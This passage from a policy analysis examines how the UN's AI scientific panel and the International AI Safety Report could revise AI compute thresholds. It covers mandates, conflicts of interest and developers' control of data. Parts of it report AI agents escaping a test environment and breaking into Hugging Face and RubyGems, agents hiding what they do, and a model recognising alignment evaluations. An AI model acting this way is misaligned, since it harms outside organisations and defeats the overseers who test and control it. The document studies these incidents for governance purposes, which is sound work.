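A two-month assessment is fast enough for a compute threshold. If the compute required for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls by about a quarter in two months, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the rate itself. The OPCW Board's advice on novichoks also took about two months, and as in that case, the rest of the revision would take longer than the assessment.

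The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI saved time by working from material others had already gathered. The brief's web page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, lists disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, and wider research. The panel has no power to demand records from a company, so it could hardly have written the brief without the disclosures and METR's findings.

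The panel also published the brief as an "advance unedited version". Oweke notes that briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports. The panel intends to post updated versions in the same place and keep a list of the earlier ones. This practice would suit an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, which needs correcting often, but a legal threshold needs more stability because a developer planning a months-long training run has to know which version of a number will apply.

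The panel's brief draws only limited conclusions from the incident. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel found that more capable systems can get better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do, but it did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adopt, such as incident reporting and layered safeguards, but made no recommendations.

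The publicity did not reflect this restraint. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), panel member Qinghua Lu said that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a story from the UN's news service carried by Global Issues, then reported that the panel had called for safeguards to be adapted. Similar reporting could present one row from a table of possible thresholds as the "UN threshold", particularly if that row looked more moderate than the rest. The panel could reduce this risk by stating the consequences of each threshold in the headline findings, though it cannot control what journalists select.

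In its July report, the panel mentions plans for further briefs, including one on AI governance instruments and how well they work. That brief would be a natural place to examine thresholds, which the panel could do without a change to its mandate.

### Was it the model or the company?

The panel's choice of subject and wording also drew criticism. In July, Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made a related case against the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and harmful shortcuts were the logical result of giving them a fixed goal, closing off the legitimate ways to reach it and enforcing the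 company's rules weakly. They wanted the panel to focus on corporate liability and careful security engineering instead of the behaviour of agents.

The panel can answer part of Tucker and colleagues' criticism. A note in the brief explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which results from companies' choices about training and deployment. The press release says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected. The brief also discusses civil liability, but notes that courts would have to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that one company might be unable to cover very large losses. The criticism of the brief's language is stronger because, despite the note, the brief describes agents as having "willingly" risked their own reward for the good of the group, which attributes a motive to them.

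The disagreement affects which threshold governments would revise. If the main problem is what the model can do, they might lower a capability threshold. If it is how the company behaves, they might extend the rules to more companies without changing the technical thresholds, for example by lowering the $500 million revenue threshold in California's law. A panel can therefore influence a revision by how it describes an incident, even without mentioning a number.

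### Conflicts of interest

Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. People in industry know things that academics do not, which is also why the ozone treaty's technology panel draws on industry. But when engineers advise on replacing a chemical, competitors who sell the replacement can often check their advice. With AI thresholds, all the leading developers might gain from the same mistake, such as a threshold high enough to exempt most of their models.

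Resolution 79/325 requires members to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their terms. It does not specify whether the public may see these disclosures or what happens if a member has a conflict. Tucker and colleagues found in July that the panel had published no individual declarations. It had named its donors but had not disclosed the amounts, the conditions, or how much of the support was money. They compared this with the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of its experts' interests, and with the IPCC, where a standing committee reviews confidential disclosures. They did not claim that anyone had captured the panel.

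In September, the British newspaper Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, according to *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). This does not show that donors changed a finding, and the brief published that week was unflattering to OpenAI. However, critics such as Tucker and colleagues argue that stories about uncontrollable agents advertise the power of the companies' models, so a severe tone is weak evidence of independence.

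The panel has some protection against pressure from officials. Its drafting staff answer to the panel on substance, and its findings need no UN approval, according to the press release. Tucker and colleagues still want a stricter separation from the secretariat, because the office that runs the secretariat has its own policy agenda. They also propose pooling donations so that no government's money pays for a particular piece of work.

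These arrangements would matter more if the panel proposed thresholds. A finding that agents can evade safeguards does little harm to any single company. But lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations could bring a company's smaller rivals under the rules that already apply to it, so employees of the company or its rivals would have an interest in the outcome. Members with such an interest could explain the technical evidence and then leave the vote to others.

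### What the military exclusion removes

The resolution's military exclusion widened over successive drafts. The second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only in describing the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments had promised to create the panel. The third draft limited the resolution itself to non-military AI. By July 2025, the fourth draft also applied the limit to all the panel's work, and the Assembly kept that wording.

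The panel's report excludes autonomous weapons, as well as the misuse of chemical and biological technology "to the extent that they concern military domain". It still covers terrorists and other non-state groups. A test of whether a model can guide someone through making a pathogen gives the same result whether the user is a terrorist or an army, so the panel could still study the tests behind a threshold for that capability.

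The panel could not study models that armed forces train or adapt in secret. How much this matters depends on the rule. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so a panel that ignored them could still advise on the Act's threshold. The gap would matter more for a treaty that limited all large training runs. In the hypothetical case of two compute thresholds, if the higher one also missed 2 military models that the panel could not see, the true break-even ratio would be 1.75 instead of 3.5. The panel would then unknowingly understate the case for the lower threshold.

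Governments could also exploit the exclusion by calling a training run military. The same general-purpose model can write software for a bank and plan missions for an army, and nobody can tell its intended use from the number of operations used to train it.

The boundary is already becoming hard to maintain. In the September press release, the panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the UN Security Council's responsibility. Two days later, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security.

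### From assessing to proposing

The panel could propose a threshold only if someone first asked it to. Its July report says that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". The General Assembly wrote the panel's mandate and could expand it by another resolution. The Global Dialogue is less able to instruct the panel, since each meeting ends only with a summary by its co-chairs. But the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must also consult governments on shared priorities for AI governance, which could include thresholds.

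Their conclusions will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when governments may decide whether the panel continues in its present form. The review is the obvious occasion to change the panel's mandate, but it is at least nine months away. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it will by then be just over a quarter of what it is now.

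The Assembly would also have to relax the ban on prescriptions, because recommending where a rule should begin is prescriptive. It could keep the ban for the yearly reports and create a separate exception for technical figures, provided that governments had already stated the threshold's purpose and how they weigh misses against false alarms. Without an exception, the panel could still act as an honest broker and publish a range of thresholds, which governments might find nearly as useful.

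Proposing revisions would also require firmer procedures. An assembly of member governments sets the IPCC's rules. The resolution that created the UN panel does not specify how the panel should make its rules, so, as Oweke notes, its co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work them out themselves. In June, Bengio described seven groups that can read each other's drafts and a small editorial team for urgent decisions. These working methods suit a report, but a proposal would also need a voting rule and a way to record dissent. If the panel required consensus, one member could block a revision. Under a simple majority, which the EU's scientific panel uses for alerts, the four technology employees could not block one even if they voted together.

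The hardest part of using the panel to revise thresholds is finding a body that can adopt its proposal. General Assembly resolutions do not normally bind states, and there is no AI treaty whose parties could vote on a new threshold. For now, a proposal would in practice be a recommendation that national or regional regulators could choose to use. California's Department of Technology, for instance, must take international standards into account in its yearly review and might consider a figure from the panel.

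American opposition limits what even a new treaty could achieve. According to the panel's report, institutions in the United States produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025. If the United States did not join, other governments could still apply an agreed threshold to American models sold in their own markets, as the EU does, but not to models that American companies train and use only at home.

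## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report surveys research on the most capable AI models and their dangers. It does not depend on a resolution or treaty, whereas the UN panel would need a new General Assembly resolution before it could propose a threshold. Independent experts published the report in full in January 2025 and again in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, also chairs the report, and under its rules, he has the final say on the text.

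### A chair with the last word

The report originated at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the participating countries agreed to support a review of the science of frontier AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), which announced the plan, limited the task to summarising existing research and ruled out policy recommendations.

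Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair decides the scope, chooses the writers and settles the final wording. Each participating government nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts and meets at least twice for each report. The chair seeks consensus among these nominees. If he cannot get it, he decides, and members who still disagree can ask for a footnote or an appendix. The IPCC's practices helped to inspire these rules, according to a UK government press release, but IPCC delegates approve a summary line by line, whereas governments comment on this report without approving it.

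If these rules applied to a threshold, Bengio could publish a figure of 10^25 operations with a footnote recording that three members preferred 10^26. Readers would see a disagreement that the UN panel's consensus text would leave out, and no single member could block a revision. But the figure would depend heavily on one person's judgement.

More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), and about 30 of them wrote it. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that people will lose control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects it to change society more gradually.

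Many of the government nominees are officials rather than researchers. In July 2025, the UK government's membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce and an adviser from the European AI Office. The UN's nominee was Amandeep Gill, whose office coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. Japan nominated Sony's chief technology officer.

### British staff and company reviewers

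Britain owns the report's copyright, and its AI Security Institute, which also tests developers' models before release, supplied nine of the 14 secretariat staff for the 2026 edition. The other five came from Mila, the AI institute in Montreal that Bengio founded. Britain presumably pays most of the cost. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Britain agreed to provide the secretariat until countries settled on a long-term international home. A year later, the secretariat was still in the British institute, according to a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The series could therefore stop if the British government changed its priorities.

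The eighteen companies that reviewed the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none of the leading Chinese developers. The writers adopted comments where they thought it appropriate. No company had a veto, but the UK government went too far when it wrote of the first edition that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". The same page mentions "valuable input" from industry leaders and says that the writers included feedback where needed. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, but the Safety Report's rules do not require this. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a developer asked for softer wording about thresholds.

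### Five publications in 21 months

Under the rules, an interim report was due in spring 2024 and a full one at the end of that year. The full report came out about a month late, in time for the Paris summit in February 2025. The last column of the table shows how much the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen since the previous publication, assuming the central estimate of a sixfold decrease each year.

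| Publication | Date | Time since the previous one | Fall in required compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | – | – |
| First full report | January 2025 | 8 months | About 70% |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | 8 months | About 70% |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | 6 weeks | About 20% |
| Second full report | February 2026 | 10 weeks | About 30% |

Bengio's team introduced Key Updates, shorter reports on part of the subject, because AI was changing too quickly for one publication a year. The first covered capabilities and their implications for risk. It attributed recent progress mainly to training models to reason step by step and to using more computation at inference, rather than to larger models. Compute thresholds don't capture this kind of progress, and governments learned of it four months before the next full edition.

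The second Key Update covered technical safeguards and risk management, and still involved outside experts. The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025) names Australia's representative on the advisory panel and four Australian organisations among the contributors. The department's page, updated on 1 June 2026, still counted only two Key Updates, so the team had apparently published none in the four months after the report's second edition.

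The evidence in that edition dates from before December 2025, so it was about two months old on publication. That is recent enough to estimate a compute threshold, but yearly editions are too infrequent for regular revisions. Those would need Key Updates on a fixed timetable, rather than only when the team sees a reason for one.

### Thresholds without recommended values

The International AI Safety Report discusses compute thresholds only briefly, as an example of rules that advances in technology can make outdated. Developers can now improve a model by using more compute at inference. The report does not say whether a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations is too high or too low.

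The 2026 edition nevertheless contains evidence relevant to a revision. Some researchers have used distillation to fine-tune highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model, which favours lowering a threshold meant to catch dangerous models. But the cost of developing the leading models has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if that growth continued. A threshold meant to follow the frontier would have to rise as those runs grow. Bengio and colleagues do not choose between these two purposes.

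Bengio and colleagues give more space to capability thresholds and compare the safety frameworks of 12 developers. OpenAI and Meta commit to stopping development at their highest level of risk, though OpenAI would resume once its safeguards were strong enough. xAI and the start-up Magic use benchmark scores, while Nvidia grades models from 1 to 5. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power put a number on acceptable risk, but few of the frameworks do. There is also no established way to check, before a model's release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues call this discussion descriptive and note that acceptable levels of risk may vary between regions.

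Such comparisons go out of date quickly. This one covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but by July 2026 the policy was at version 3.4. Readers can also mistake a description for advice. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that the report highlights capability thresholds as one of several "practical approaches" to reducing serious failures. The International AI Safety Report describes the effectiveness of the developers' frameworks as uncertain.

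One reason for this uncertainty is that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, researchers fine-tuned models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores barely changed. Adam Beaumont, who directs the AI Security Institute, also said in New Delhi in February that models score differently when they can use more computation at inference, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). A model could therefore fall below a capability threshold when tested with little computation and above it when tested with more, so a panel that proposed such a threshold would also have to specify how much computation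 the test allows.

Bengio and colleagues also want to help policymakers with the evidence dilemma. They note that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. Frequent revision reduces this danger because a mistaken threshold can be corrected sooner. This is a good argument for starting with a provisional figure, provided someone has the authority to change it.

### Support from 29 nations

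The advisory panel for the 2026 edition had nominees from the UN, the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and 29 nations, including Britain, China, India, Japan and Saudi Arabia. The United States was the only country with a nominee on the July 2025 list to drop out. It commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether American officials objected to the content or were withdrawing from international commitments more generally.

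The team published the report without American support, which would have been difficult under the IPCC's rules. But a government's backing also means less than it does at the IPCC, because a country supports the report by nominating an adviser, and the text does not necessarily represent any government's views. China's participation, for example, would not commit it to a threshold that Bengio proposed. The United States also voted against the members of the UN panel, so neither body has the support of the country where most leading developers are based.

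### From evidence to policy options

The Safety Report has only the first of the five roles, assessment. Its organisers present each edition around an AI summit, but summits do not set binding thresholds, and no authority has to respond to the findings. The mandate is also fairly weak. The 2024 rules covered only the first report, with a review before any further reports, and called for reconsidering the panel's membership after every summit.

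The report's weak mandate makes its rules easier to change. The chair and the advisory panel agreed the rules between themselves, so they could presumably drop the ban on recommendations without a UN vote. But governments could leave just as easily, and some probably would if the report began to name thresholds that affected their companies.

Bengio has suggested the smaller step of adding a stage between the science and the political decision. According to Digital Watch, he proposed in New Delhi that experts use this stage to set out reasonable policy options, including doing nothing, and the expected consequences of each. They would not recommend an option, so they would be acting as what Pielke calls an honest broker.

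The team already has much of the expertise needed to estimate algorithmic efficiency. Its writing group includes Anson Ho, lead author of the study that gave the central estimate of sixfold a year. Besides summarising published papers, the 2026 edition included scenarios developed with the OECD and forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. A similar arrangement could produce regular estimates of algorithmic efficiency.

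Bengio's standard of rigour could make it hard for the report to propose threshold revisions. He told the same audience that scientists writing for policymakers should claim only what they are totally sure about. Hardly any estimate for a threshold would meet that standard, because published figures for the yearly fall in required compute differ widely. The writers would have to state probabilities, as IPCC authors do, and accept that some of their central estimates will turn out wrong.

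Options would also need a stable publisher. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed a group of scientists that would report quickly, with a permanent host institution and a broader membership than the British-backed report. It warned that the risk assessments could lose speed and focus if one organisation ran both this group and the UN's slower process.

### Two bodies and one chair

To complement the UN panel, Bengio's team limited the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI and dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. Both bodies still cover the risks that matter most for thresholds, and they largely agree. Both consider current tests unreliable and measure progress partly by the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Both also describe the evidence dilemma, called an "evidence challenge" in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026),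 Xinhua's account of the UN panel's July report.

If both bodies concluded that a threshold was too high, a regulator could not treat this as two independent findings. In an invented example, the regulator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that its threshold is too high. Each body reaches that conclusion 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. After one body reports that the threshold is too high, the probability rises to 80%. If a second, fully independent body agrees, it rises to

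0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%.

Suppose that half the time the second body adopts the first one's conclusion because it relies on the same people or studies. Both then report "too high" in 72% of cases when that is true and 12% when it is false. When both report it, the probability that they are right is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.12), or 86%. The second report raises the probability by 6 percentage points instead of 14.

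The more visible link is that Bengio chairs both bodies, though he has less control at the UN, where he has a co-chair and 40 members seek a broad consensus. He also campaigns on the issue. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, on 23 September 2026, he called uncontrolled AI an unprecedented threat and accused the leading companies of offering no convincing technical solutions. Pielke would accept such open advocacy, but a developer that disliked a threshold from either body could cite the speech to justify rejecting it. In New Delhi, Bengio acknowledged that he, like everyone, has biases, and said this is why a group has to check each claim.

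Reliance on the same studies is probably the greater problem for a compute threshold, and a different chair would not solve it. Only a few teams have estimated how fast the required compute falls, and both bodies would have to use their results. If the central estimate is wrong because the LLaMA models behind it are atypical, both bodies could make the same mistake however carefully they worked. Their agreement would show that they had interpreted the studies the same way, but confirming the estimate would require another team to measure algorithmic efficiency on different models.

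## The capability data that developers hold

To measure algorithmic efficiency on other models, a research team would need to know how much compute went into training them. For the most capable models, usually only the developer knows this. Developers also hold most of the other capability data, meaning information on what a model can do and how they made it.

| Capability data | Why a panel needs it | Who holds it |
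|---|---|---|
| Training compute | To see which models a compute threshold covers | The developer; a cloud provider may know the hours of chip use |
| Efficiency gains from new methods | To estimate how fast a compute threshold decays | The developer, from its own experiments |
| Test results | To count the dangerous models on each side of a threshold | The developer, and sometimes an outside evaluator |
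| Elicitation effort, or how hard testers tried to draw out a model's best performance | To judge whether a low score means a low ability | Whoever ran the test |
| Safeguards and their failures | To judge how much harm a capable model could do in use | The developer; outsiders can probe released models |
| Incidents | To check whether tests predicted real behaviour | The developer, and any victims who notice |
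| Unreleased models | To set a threshold for models that are about to appear | The developer |

### Why published research is late and selective

The IPCC, the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report all work mainly from research that others have published. Outside researchers can usually study a model only after its release, when the developer may already have a stronger one. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gives figures for three unreleased Anthropic models. 机器之心's Chinese-language account of the article, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

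Fable 5.2, the strongest released Claude model, scored 179.4, while Anthropic's strongest internal model, from November, scored 186.3. Even if a panel had tested every public Claude model, the strongest one it tested would have been 6.9 points behind Anthropic's internal model. That gap was larger than the 4.7-point gain from Fable 5, released in June, to its successor Fable 5.1, released in August.

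Companies also publish selectively, because describing a better training method in a paper gives it to competitors. The most valuable methods are therefore the least likely to appear. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their own algorithmic progress every few months, and he urges them to publish the data. Outsiders can't easily reproduce the data, because some methods help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A university team that can afford only small runs would miss most of that gain.

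Public benchmarks are even less useful for judging how much AI speeds up AI research, which is the subject of one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this takes direct evidence from inside AI developers. The independent evaluator METR saw such evidence at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a panel that cited those conclusions would be relying on METR's judgement about evidence the panel could not examine.

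Governments have similar difficulties. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in July that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. It also found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves.

### The compute estimates that were too high

Kaplan also revealed in his article that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He explained that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability. He thought a developer might in future be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run.

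Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, wrote in a reply to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that he had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models, equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. After the disclosure, he lowered this to about 25,000 chips and assumed that Anthropic had used 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so an outsider who counted the chips correctly could still get the number of operations wrong by a factor of two. Together, Nesov's two corrections reduce the estimate roughly fourfold, to about 7.5 × 10^25.

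If a panel had used his original figure to review California's threshold of 10^26, it would have concluded that the law easily covered these models, when they were probably below the threshold. If lawmakers had asked the panel to update the threshold as the frontier advanced, it might have suggested a higher one, which would have exempted more of the leading models.

The panel would also have underestimated how fast the threshold decays. At the central estimate of sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 36 in two years. Suppose the panel knows the true training compute of an older model but overestimates that of an equally capable new one by a factor of 4. It would then measure a fall of

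36 / 4 = 9,

which is only threefold a year. If it kept lowering the threshold at that rate, the threshold would be four times too high after two more years. An error that affected both models equally would cancel out. But developers have become more secretive about training, so outsiders probably make larger errors about recent models.

A panel can learn from Kaplan's disclosure which way the estimates were wrong, but not by how much for each model. A regulator deciding whether to lower a threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 would need to know whether a model took 9 × 10^25 operations or 2 × 10^25. The word "most" also allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models, Anthropic's most capable, may have taken more than 10^26 operations.

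The disclosure also came in December, although Anthropic had released the models over the year. According to 机器之心, the company has called since June for a compute threshold of 10^25 for large developers, and the new information supports that position. This is no reason to doubt the figure, but a panel that relies on voluntary disclosures is more likely to learn facts that help the developer's case.

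### How the facts of the Hugging Face attack came out

Some capability data reaches outsiders late because the developer does not have it either. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an internal alert started the inquiry in which OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

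More facts emerged over the next two months. The table draws partly on a timeline in *'Warning shots' for AI* by 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit that considers losing control of AI the world's most pressing problem.

| Date in 2026 | What the public learned |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent |
| 21 July | OpenAI confirms that its agents were responsible |
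| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |
| Early August | OpenAI staff tell a security conference that the activities leading to the attack began in May |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |
| 4 September | Outside researchers show that OpenAI agents made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June |
| 11 September | OpenAI confirms an attack on the software service RubyGems, two months before the one on Hugging Face |

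The UN panel completed its first report by 1 July. The RubyGems attack and many of the wiki edits had happened by then, but the panel could not have considered them because the public did not hear of them until September.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A threshold that applied only on release would not have covered it. A panel could not have learned of the danger from published research either, because outside researchers had no access to the model.

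### What METR was given

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine how the agents had behaved. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

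OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After Wijk and colleagues pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which were also in the first set. They significantly expanded and revised their report as a result. If they had stopped after their first two-day visit, as originally planned, they could have published an honest report based on a much less complete sample.

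OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with them. The scope excluded the earlier activity in May, a later intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model, which the company had locked away.

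OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30, whereas the investigators' private report had included more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they mention in the text.

METR depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators knew that their report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say these concerns influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. They had too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

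In its September brief, the UN panel could compare these accounts and relate them to safety practices in other industries, but it could not supply the information they left out. According to 80,000 Hours, nobody had independently investigated the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The wider pattern matters more for a threshold than this one incident, because a panel would need to know how often models of a given capability behave this way.

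Adding up the incidents that developers report would not provide it either. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, compares disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute and finds a different level of detail in each. The number of reports also depends on how hard developers look. In late July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into the systems of outside organisations. A developer that had not done such a review could truthfully have said it knew of no incidents.

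### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

A developer's staff can help an evaluator learn which records exist and what they mean. A dispute at OpenAI shows how fragile this access to staff can be. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

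OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

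It is unclear from these accounts who was right. A developer has legitimate reasons to control sensitive information, including the security of its models, and an employee can break the rules with good intentions. But other employees have heard a former colleague link a dismissal to contact with an evaluator. Some will probably be more careful about what they say, even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. A panel that relied on informal contacts could then lose information even if no company refused a request.

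### Misleading a panel with true statements

A developer can mislead a panel by publishing only some of its results, even if they are all accurate. Suppose it runs ten tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon, and the model succeeds on three. If the developer publishes only the seven failures, the model will look harmless.

Weak testing can have the same effect. A model that succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts will usually fail if testers let it try once. If they let it try 20 times, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is

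1 − 0.9^20 = 88%.

A panel that learns only that "the model failed" cannot tell which test the developer ran. Results also depend on how much computation the model can use for reasoning. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let some agents use far more than its customers can buy. In Kaplan's comparison of Claude with OpenAI's models, as 机器之心 points out, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in the configurations available to the public. The comparison may therefore understate what OpenAI's models can do inside the company.

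If a panel reviews a threshold once a year and a developer reports a worrying result a week after the panel stops taking evidence, the threshold may not reflect that result for another year. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the developer delayed on purpose or needed the extra week to check its work.

### When a developer's data sets its own limit

Most of the figures that developers publish today do not determine what developers are allowed to do. If they did, companies would have more reason to distort them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI development by limiting how much of its compute a company spends on making models more capable. They warn that such a slowdown would create strong pressure to exploit loopholes, and that companies' basic records of compute use would not be reliable enough to verify it. For example, a company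 could gain by recording work on stronger models as something else.

Developers can skew some capability measures more easily than others. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss generally means a stronger model, so a developer facing such a limit would want to report a higher loss.

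Kaplan thinks a developer could easily make its measured loss look worse. According to 机器之心, his examples include changing how training adjustments shrink towards the end of the run, and measuring loss on text in an unfamiliar format. Neither has to weaken the finished model, and customers do not pay for low loss. By contrast, to score worse on a broad index of abilities, a developer has to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie.

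Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns in later training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on Anthropic's index (137 against 149). A limit based on loss alone could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the stronger model.

Tests of dangerous abilities are probably as easy to shade as loss. Few customers choose a model for its knowledge of weapons, so a developer loses little business if it tests that knowledge half-heartedly. One wrong result could change a panel's advice. In the invented case of two compute thresholds, suppose that weak testing makes one of the 2 dangerous models that the higher threshold misses look harmless. The panel would then count 1 miss and 1 false alarm at the higher threshold, and 9 false alarms instead of 8 at the lower one. The lower threshold would appear better only if

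M + F > 9F, that is, M > 8F,

when the true condition is M > 3.5F. A government that considered a miss 5 times as bad as a false alarm would choose the wrong threshold.

Developers can also have reasons to exaggerate danger. A company that already meets strict rules might want a lower threshold to impose the same costs on smaller rivals, and alarming test results would help it argue for one. Claims of dangerous abilities can impress investors and customers. Anthropic's call for a threshold of 10^25 would be equally consistent with such a motive and with genuine concern about risk, and the lower threshold would also cover more of Anthropic's own models. A panel could not assume that every developer understates its results and adjust them all upwards, because some may exaggerate.

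### Models that notice they are being tested

Even a developer that tests thoroughly and publishes everything may have misleading data, because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

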